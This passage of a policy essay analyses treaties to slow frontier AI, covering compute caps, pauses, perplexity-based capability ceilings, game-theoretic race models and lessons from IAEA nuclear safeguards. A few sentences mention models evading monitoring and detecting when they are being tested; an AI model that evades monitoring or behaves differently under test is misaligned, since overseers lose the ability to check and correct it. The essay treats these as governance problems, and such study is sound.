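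A ban on human research may no longer be enough either. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models then in use did not clearly seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so they focused their controls on training and left people largely free to run existing models. They acknowledged that AI capable of automating its own development would require controls on running models too. OpenAI's models have since produced major new results in mathematics. If a legally operated model can also discover better training methods, restricting human researchers will address only part of the problem.

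If an agreement limits training but not research, cheating can become more attractive the longer the limit lasts. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), points out that developers restrained only in what they train will keep accumulating better methods. If research tripled the usefulness of each chip every year, then after five years every chip would be 243 times as useful to whoever broke the agreement first.

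### Pauses

A pause limits when developers may advance, but the parties must still define advancing. In practice, a pause is a temporary compute cap, research ban or capability ceiling, and it has the weaknesses of whichever one the parties choose. It also adds the problem of deciding when to end the pause.

The best-known recent proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In Plan A, the course it recommends, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. AI then advances under joint supervision until the two countries pause development in 2035, and they resume in 2040. *AI 2040* says superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

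Plan A is much more permissive than the MIRI agreement. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes rapid scaling in the early 2030s, then a halt once models match human geniuses, so that researchers can work on alignment. The deal bans runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can follow. Even so, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would double roughly every year and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. The AI Futures Project also considered a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S, but according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it prefers a slowdown in which research on aligning and controlling AI continues.

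One way to define a slowdown is to limit the share of its compute that a company may use for research and development. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, give the example of 80% for serving customers and 20% for research. This would leave products largely untouched, but a percentage is a weak limit when the total is growing. If a company used half its compute for research before the rule, cutting the share to 20% would reduce its research compute by 60%. If its stock of chips then doubled every year, its research compute would return to the original amount in about 16 months.

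The next choice is between a fixed end date and an end condition. If Plan A's dates were written into a treaty, they would amount to a five-year pause. A date is unambiguous and easy to agree on, and a government can tell its companies how long they have to wait. But alignment research may not finish by then. As the date approaches, each party also has reason to stockpile chips and prepare its next training run, since the others are probably doing the same.

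Scher and colleagues would keep their proposed agreement in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest that before it ends, alignment researchers should have had years of success, with broad consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also suggest having strong controls on misuse and a single internationally monitored project to take development forward. They expect this might take decades, and think a five-year pause could substantially reduce the risk but still be too short.

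These conditions address the actual danger, but somebody has to decide whether they have been met. A country that is behind in AI, or that distrusts the others, can always call the evidence insufficient, while one that is ahead may accept it early. If either has a veto, a pause intended to be temporary could continue indefinitely, and a country that expects this may refuse to sign.

Nuclear treaties have used both approaches. New START had a fixed term, which the parties extended once, and nothing replaced its limits when it expired. The NPT had a better compromise, in Article X, which required members to meet 25 years after the treaty entered into force and decide whether to continue it indefinitely or for a further fixed period. In 1995 they made it permanent. An AI pause agreement could likewise set a date by which the parties must decide whether to continue it, and state explicitly that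 the limits remain in place until they agree otherwise.

### Capability ceilings

A capability ceiling addresses the actual concern most directly, and it would cover a small but dangerous model that a compute cap would allow. But it is hard to find a measurement that rival companies can share and that works before the model does any harm.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist recommends perplexity as a measure of capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it always gives the correct token a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Better models have lower perplexity, so limiting capability means setting a minimum perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity,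 called the loss.

According to OpenAI figures collected in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had one of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at log-perplexities between 0.70 and 0.68, or a perplexity of about 2.

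He proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for labs to agree on limits, with safeguards before each step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

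A limit on perplexity, unlike a limit on FLOP, remains effective when developers find more efficient ways to train a model on text, because the improvement appears as a lower loss. Developers can also forecast the loss before an expensive run, which makes a perplexity limit more practical than a test of whether a finished model can, for example, help design a pathogen.

Its main drawback is that it measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as they want. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measurements and published Anthropic's own pretraining losses,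 but stressed that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

Kaplan's strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his reply. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A perplexity limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

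He also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes the same point with the absurd example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary English, and keeping the test passages secret would not help, because nearly any passage long enough to be useful contains a Z. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks most other measures would be even easier to manipulate.

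Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a badly chosen limit could make AI more dangerous even while slowing its development.

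*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of those models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve their pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, and companies barred from improving pretraining would presumably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

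A smaller technical problem is that loss per token depends on how a company divides text into tokens, and companies do this differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1.2 per word. One uses 1.2 tokens per word, so its loss per token is 1.0. The other uses 1.5, so its loss per token is 0.8 and it looks considerably more advanced. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI and would therefore appear closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied, correctly, that the numbers are not hard to adjust, since one can measure loss per character instead, but a technical choice like this in a treaty can still favour one party.

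Pachocki acknowledged many of these difficulties, including that laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure ignores later training, and he never proposed relying on perplexity alone. Larsen and colleagues, who work at the organisation behind Plan A, conclude that even a simple version of his limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways of slowing development. Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

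These additions cover more of the danger, but developers can measure them only once the model exists. The measurements also depend on the model behaving in tests as it would in use. Pachocki himself expects future models to get better at detecting when they are being tested, which would make a ceiling based on tests less reliable as models become more dangerous.

Arms control offers a modest precedent for limiting capability rather than compute. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, capping the explosive yield rather than the material used. It did not enter into force until 1990, after long arguments about how to measure the other side's explosions, even though both sides agreed on the unit of yield. AI capability has no comparable agreed unit.

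### How close a member may lawfully come

The NPT has the same drafting problem. Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring nuclear weapons and Article IV protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy, but the treaty never mentions uranium enrichment, which can serve either purpose.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need fuel with 3% to 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. Centrifuges that produce reactor fuel can also produce weapons-grade uranium, and a country with a large supply of reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Ignoring losses, a plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven of them uranium-235, has to remove some 825 of the other atoms to reach 4%. Removing another 140 brings the uranium to 20%, and only 27 more brings it to 90%.

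William Foster, who led the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate in 1968 that enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), provided the material was under safeguards. Whether an activity breached the treaty therefore depended largely on its purpose. Japan enriches uranium and separates plutonium under this rule, and few governments object. Iran's enrichment to 60% caused a crisis, but the NPT sets no maximum level, so Iran's opponents had to argue about its intentions and its record with inspectors. The 2015 nuclear deal had capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% for 15 years, but the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the cap.

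Article II of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues treats anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation as trying to create superintelligence. An inspector who finds an unauthorised run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore does not have to prove what it was for.

The draft lets members keep their chips, so they could still be within hours of a breach. At the per-chip speed Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s, a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in under three hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. They considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, which might force a defector to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against it because they wanted to preserve the benefits of existing AI and were optimistic about monitoring.

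Plan A would allow members to come closer still. By 2035 both countries would have models as capable as human geniuses and the data centres to run them, and each would be relying on the other not to take the next step.

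## Working out who would gain by breaking the agreement

The amount of inspection and punishment an agreement needs depends on what each party would gain by breaking it. Some parties would keep to a limit as long as they were confident their rivals were doing the same. Others would break it even then, and a few may not want a limit at all. A government could belong to any of these groups, depending on how dangerous it thinks advanced AI is.

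### Two games built from four outcomes

When two parties can each refrain or advance, four outcomes are possible: both refrain, both advance, only the first advances, or only the second advances. How each party ranks these outcomes determines what kind of problem the agreement has to solve.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party most prefers to advance alone, then for both to refrain, then for both to advance, and last to refrain alone. Whatever the other does, each does better by advancing, as in the earlier example of ten states deciding whether to arm. In an assurance game, each party likes mutual restraint best but would still rather advance than be the only one to refrain. Mutual restraint is then stable because neither party gains by leaving it. A race is also stable, and which outcome occurs depends on what each party expects the other to do.

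Suppose a government values parity with its rival at 50, sole victory at 100 and catastrophe at 0. If it thinks its own advance would end in catastrophe with probability p, advancing alone is worth 100 × (1 − p). When p is above 50%, this is less than 50, so the government prefers mutual restraint to advancing alone. Suppose also that losing a race without a catastrophe is worth 10, and that if both advance, each has an even chance of winning.

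| Believed chance of catastrophe | I alone advance | Both refrain | Both advance | The other alone advances | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 50 | 52 | 9.5 | No wish for an agreement |
| 20% | 80 | 50 | 44 | 8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 40 | 50 | 22 | 4 | Assurance game |
| 80% | 20 | 50 | 11 | 2 | Assurance game |

The rows differ only in how high the government believes the risk is. Below about 9%, it would rather race than have both sides refrain, so it gains nothing from an agreement. Between 9% and 50%, it wants the agreement but would cheat on it unless cheating carried a penalty. Above 50%, it needs reassurance that its rival will refrain, but less of it as the perceived risk rises. At 60%, it should refrain only if it is at least 64% sure that its rival will, while at 80% it needs to be only 23% sure.

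The switch at 50% depends on the values in the example. A government that valued catastrophe at −100 instead of 0 would switch at 25%.

Analysts disagree about which game describes the AI race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, adopts the pessimistic framing in its title, and the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) makes the fullest case for an assurance game. It argues that a country has a strong reason to race only if superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. But a technology that powerful would also tempt rivals to attack before it was finished, be disastrous if it escaped control, and let the few people in charge of it overthrow their own government, so the dangers grow with the military advantage.

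Katzke and Futerman also show how a frightened government could still choose to race. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Washington considers being at China's mercy as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. That decision depends heavily on the 20%, which is a guess about China's intentions. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of such a race so far. If so, American policy may be based on too high an estimate, and could itself make China as likely to build superintelligence as Washington fears.

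Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, is sceptical of this exercise because analysts have no agreed way of finding out how governments rank the four outcomes, so the conclusion mostly follows from the ranking they assume. He adds that states have to bargain over the terms before they can break them. If they expect an agreement to last, they have more to lose by breaking it, but also more reason to hold out for better terms. An AI cap that might fix the two countries' relative positions for decades would be an extreme case of this.

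### Races in which rivals can respond

The example above assumes that each party chooses only once. In practice, developers watch one another and adjust their speed in response, and fear of restarting a race might keep them to the agreement. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when that fear would be enough to make two profit-seeking firms slow down without a government forcing them to.

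In their model, each firm chooses a development speed between zero and one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g below one. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability is ahead of safety research. Once either firm gets ahead, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's rises. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety research.

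The result depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that summarises the danger of racing from a safe starting point.

| Effective hazard | Which behaviour can last | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Both firms earn enough from faster growth to accept the risk |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | Each firm paces if its rival will, and otherwise races |
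| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Slowing down pays even beside a rival that never does |

The two cutoffs differ because a firm that slows down together with its rival gives up less than one that slows down alone. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to g = 0.9, firms would gain less by outrunning it, so the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2 and a much smaller danger would persuade firms to slow down.

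The middle range is an assurance game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from that range, if the rival never slows down, a leader that does so earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced. That small loss is enough to make slowing down irrational without some assurance that the rival will slow down too.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may see an advance only after a lag L. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of (1 − g)L, which its rival cannot erase by racing later. With g = 0.5 and a six-month lag, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress. In the middle range, pacing may therefore survive only if the lag is short enough, which gives firms a reason to let outside evaluators report on their unreleased models. At low hazard, pacing fails however short the lag is.

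Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents an earlier model in which a firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If the firms cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will stop first.

These results are encouraging for firms that start close to the safe level. If safety research is already far behind, the leader in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up. The firms in the paper also agree on how large the danger is, whereas real companies disagree. A company that believes the danger is in the bottom range will not slow down just because a rival believes it is in the top range.

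### When knowing a rival's position makes a race worse

Transparency can also do harm. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that each decide how much safety to give up for speed. A state with a performance lead of d wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−md)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With d = 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% if m is 20.

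When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they turn out to be far apart, because the leader has room to be careful and the follower has little chance of winning. If they turn out to be close, both cut safety to get ahead. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. In the extreme case where the slightest lead guarantees victory, two almost equal rivals abandon nearly all their precautions.

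The missile build-up of the 1950s shows how secrecy can speed up a race. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rapidly built more of its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Openness can also speed up a race. When the launch of Sputnik in 1957 proved publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, the United States at once gave its own satellite programme priority.

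Fudenberg and Koh favour disclosure more than Emery-Xu and colleagues do, mainly because the firms in their model can respond when a rival speeds up, so disclosure exposes cheating. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose their level of safety only once, so disclosure just tells them how close the race is. Near-equal rivals should therefore be more willing to reveal their capabilities as part of an agreement than before they have one.

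### What states did with the nuclear option

Counts of nuclear programmes vary with the definitions, but about 30 states have at least explored building a bomb. Fewer than 20 went on to pursue one seriously, and ten succeeded. Only South Africa has given up weapons it built itself. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned to Russia the Soviet warheads they had inherited. States such as Sweden, Brazil and Libya ended their programmes before they had a weapon.

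In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Sonali Singh and Christopher Way used data from 1945 to 2000 to test what distinguished the states that went further toward nuclear weapons. They treated exploring, pursuing and acquiring the weapons as separate steps. States with a long-running rivalry or frequent military disputes were much more likely to seek a bomb, while states allied with a great power were less likely to. Wealth and industry also mattered, because a state needs the means to build a bomb as well as a reason to want one.

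These findings fit the four outcomes, because refraining alone is more dangerous for a state with a hostile neighbour and more bearable for one with a protective ally. They also help explain why Japan and Germany have refrained despite having far more technical capacity than North Korea. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute much of the restraint under the NPT to the wide and well-known gap between the nuclear powers and everyone else, which would make a race futile. This may apply to many members, but it does not explain the restraint of those that could build a bomb fairly quickly.

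It is harder to tell how much of this restraint the NPT caused, because many members never wanted nuclear weapons. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, 2016) tries to correct for this by comparing members with non-members that were similarly inclined to accept such commitments, as estimated from their records on other treaties. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

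This is good evidence that the treaty did more than attract states already willing to forgo nuclear weapons, but it has limits. A state's record on other treaties is an imperfect guide to its secret military plans, and fewer than 20 serious programmes is a small sample. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all ran weapons programmes while they were members. The treaty seems to have reduced the number of defectors without stopping the most determined.

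South Africa shows how much the gain from having a bomb can change. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a programme that put secrecy ahead of speed from 1971. The United States was suspicious enough to stop supplying nuclear fuel, but did not know how far the work had gone. South Africa assembled its first weapon, a simple fission bomb, in 1979 and had six by 1990. At the time it had few friends, and Cuban troops with Soviet support were fighting in nearby Angola.

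By the end of the 1980s Cuba had agreed to withdraw from Angola, the Cold War was ending and South Africa's government was preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid. President F. W. de Klerk had the weapons dismantled before the country joined the NPT in 1991, and revealed their existence only in 1993. He also wanted to end South Africa's isolation, and his government may not have wanted its successors to inherit the bombs. The treaty made the decision binding and let inspectors check it, but South Africa's reasons for wanting a bomb had weakened first. The case is therefore better evidence that changed circumstances can produce restraint than that a treaty can.

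### Profit as a reason to defect

A nuclear weapons programme earns nothing, and NPT members can have nuclear power without one, so a government that forgoes weapons is mainly giving up military power. In AI, the training run that breaks a compute cap may also produce a best-selling product, so a company has a reason to break the cap even if its government feels secure.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how strong this commercial pressure could be. Several AI laboratories share the risk of a catastrophe but compete for a prize that is more likely to go to whoever arrives early. Each decides what share of its compute to spend on improving capabilities. Gan asks how large a reduction in risk would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. For each of N laboratories, the answer is:

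Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a laboratory that delays alone for a month needs a total cut in cumulative hazard of about 8.3% to justify the delay. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of that total. Under a common rule that slows all three laboratories equally, no laboratory loses its place, and a cut of 0.25% is enough to justify the month.

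The table shows what this means for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

| Behaviour of the three laboratories | Share of compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to the common-rule pace | 35% at each of the other two | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

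The period lasts 18 months if all three race and 69 months under the common rule. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves only 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk, partly because two of the three sources of danger remain. If the other two had not slowed at all, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%.

Gan's percentages are illustrative. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set κ at the level that makes racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, so the importance of the prize is largely an assumption of the model. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, and competition for the prize explains less than half of the difference on average. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Gan concludes from it that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI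 and chip companies signed in September 2026, leaves the incentive to race in place because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

More competitors make the problem worse. In Gan's main case, the risk reduction needed to justify a month's delay rises from 5.0% with two laboratories to 10.6% with four. Barrett (1998) proved a related result for countries in a prisoner's dilemma in *A Theory of International Co-operation*. Only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing treaty, but "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as 200, depending on the problem. Treaties can hold 200 countries together only when the gains from cooperation are small.

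Investors add to the pressure on a company not to stop alone, since they can move their money to a competitor that continues. They might favour a common rule, however, because each company could cut its spending without losing ground if everyone slowed down. Developers spend enormous sums on data centres, partly to keep up with each other, and many customers have yet to make full use of existing models. Fudenberg and Koh note that leaders of several American AI firms said in September 2026 that they supported pacing. One would expect such statements in an assurance game, but a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down would also make them.

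### How leaders and followers differ

The parties considered so far have been much alike, but the United States and China are not equally placed. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states with different chances of winning, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They measure how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good a safe victory would be.

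Their formulas give very different answers for equal and unequal rivals. Suppose the winner takes everything and there is moderate uncertainty about who will win. If the two states are evenly matched, each will pause as long as the other does, provided a catastrophe would be at least 0.8 times as bad as victory would be good. If one of them has an 88% chance of winning, it will pause whatever the other does, since caution barely threatens its lead. The follower joins it only if a catastrophe would be at least 2.1 times as bad as victory would be good. Otherwise it keeps racing, because taking risks is its best chance of catching up.

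The model overstates how attractive pausing is to the leader, because a "pause" in the model means developing with full precautions, and one side still wins. A leader that stopped altogether would give up, or at least postpone, its victory. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the point about followers, reporting the same tendency in a simplified race.

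In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a follower that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise another result from this work, which is that a wider gap between leader and follower makes a race safer when hostility is low but more dangerous when it is high.

The gap in computing power between the United States and China is wide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. A training run that took one month using all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei produces far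 fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

This comparison covers only two sites, and a country can spread a training run over several, but it suggests that the two governments would worry about different things. The United States would probably have longer to notice and respond if China broke a compute cap than China would if the United States broke it. China therefore has more to fear from cheating, and it may also see a cap as a way of making its second place permanent. The United States has less to fear from cheating but gives up a larger lead by stopping.

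Chinese models are closer to the frontier than these figures suggest, and the two governments disagree about why. One reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap was narrowing, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

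Who would gain by breaking the agreement depends partly on how much of China's progress comes from copying American models through distillation. If Chinese companies depend mainly on copying, they would slow down soon after the American ones stopped, because there would be no stronger models to learn from. China would then gain little by continuing alone, and the United States could pause at less risk, a possibility raised in the newsletter *America First*. If copying explains only a small part of China's progress, China could use an American pause to catch up and eventually overtake the United States. An American government that attributes most of China's progress to distillation therefore has a weaker case for saying that slowing down first is too risky.

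## What inspectors learned from nuclear safeguards

A government thinking of cheating has to consider how likely the others are to find out. That depends on verification, the methods parties use to check each other's compliance. Nuclear inspectors have practised it since about 1960, and much of what they do today is a response to past failures.

The first serious plan for nuclear control, the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report by American officials and scientists, concluded that inspectors could not reliably police dangerous plants in national hands. It proposed that an international body own the plants, so that any privately or nationally owned plant would be an obvious breach. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the version put to the United Nations. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. Under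 the NPT, countries own their plants, so inspectors have to check what happens inside them.

### From declaration to conclusion

Safeguards begin when each non-nuclear-weapon state declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where the material is and how its facilities are designed. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors compare each building with its drawings, partly to look for pipes or doors someone could use to take material past the measuring points.

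Under the original rule, states normally did not have to send the IAEA the design of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran could therefore build much of its Natanz enrichment plant without telling anyone, until an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. A modified rule requires states to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. Iran stopped applying this rule in 2021. The IAEA knows of no other state that has significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement but does not follow the rule.

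The next step is material accounting, which resembles checking a warehouse's stock against its books:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg should end with 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109 kg, someone may have taken the missing kilogram to make a bomb, but it may also be stuck in the pipes or be a measurement error.

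Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. A camera above a pool of spent fuel takes pictures too often for anyone to remove the fuel between two of them. These devices give inspectors what they call continuity of knowledge, so they do not need to remeasure everything at every visit.

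During an inspection, inspectors count items, weigh some of them, take samples and measure radiation. The IAEA then decides whether it can conclude that the state's declared material has stayed in peaceful use. If it cannot, the matter goes to its board of 35 governments, which votes on whether the state is in breach of its safeguards agreement. If the board finds a breach, the agency's statute requires it to report the state to the United Nations Security Council.

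The IAEA board's decision to report a country to the UN Security Council depends on politics as well as on the inspectors' technical findings. The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but delayed the report for over a year to give Iran time to cooperate, according to a four-power statement in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). It voted for the report in September 2026 by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

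### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors cannot find every missing gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA designs its work around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into the metal parts of a bomb, and sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

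| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make the metal parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | Between a week and three weeks | One month |
| Unused uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Between a week and three weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | One to three months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to 12 months | One year |

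The conversion times assume that the state has prepared a workshop and everything else it needs. Even so, the goals do not guarantee a warning in time. A government that removed plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have the parts ready before the next one. The system relies on deterrence, since the government would have to expect discovery within weeks. It also relies on few states holding such material.

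The official "significant quantities" are also debatable. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and in 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that a significant quantity should be about an eighth of the official amount.

Inspectors can use the significant quantity to work out how many items they need to check. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers, each holding 1 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A government that wants a significant quantity, 25 kg, must empty 25 of them. If inspectors open 90 containers at random, they have a 91% chance of missing any given emptied one, so the chance that they miss all 25 is about 0.91²⁵, or 9%. Checking 9% of the containers therefore gives them about a 91% chance of catching the diversion.

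Accounting works much less well where plutonium flows through a plant as a liquid. A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, separates about 8 tonnes of plutonium. A typical error of 1% in the annual balance would be 80 kg. For inspectors to detect a loss 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the typical error, or some 260 kg, which is more than 30 significant quantities. Monthly balances with the same percentage error would reduce the detectable loss to about 22 kg a month, though someone could still take smaller amounts over many months.

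In 2003, Japan disclosed that the accounting records of its Tokai reprocessing plant were short by 206 kg of plutonium after about 25 years of operation. It later attributed most of the difference to waste, radioactive decay and corrections to earlier estimates. Nobody has shown that Japan diverted any of it, but the case shows why inspectors at such plants depend on cameras, seals and instruments that monitor the process directly, as well as on records.

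### Iraq and what nobody had declared

All of this tests whether a state's declaration is correct. Before 1991, inspectors did much less to test whether the declaration was complete. On routine inspections they visited agreed points in declared facilities and had little opportunity to look elsewhere.

Iraq took advantage of this. It had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. During the 1980s it secretly worked on enriching uranium, some of it in other buildings on the same site. One method used large electromagnets called calutrons, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned as inefficient. Western intelligence agencies missed the calutrons because they were looking for more modern equipment.

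In 1991, inspectors found a nuclear programme in Iraq that years of routine visits had not revealed. The Security Council had given them the right to go almost anywhere after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In June, a team near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

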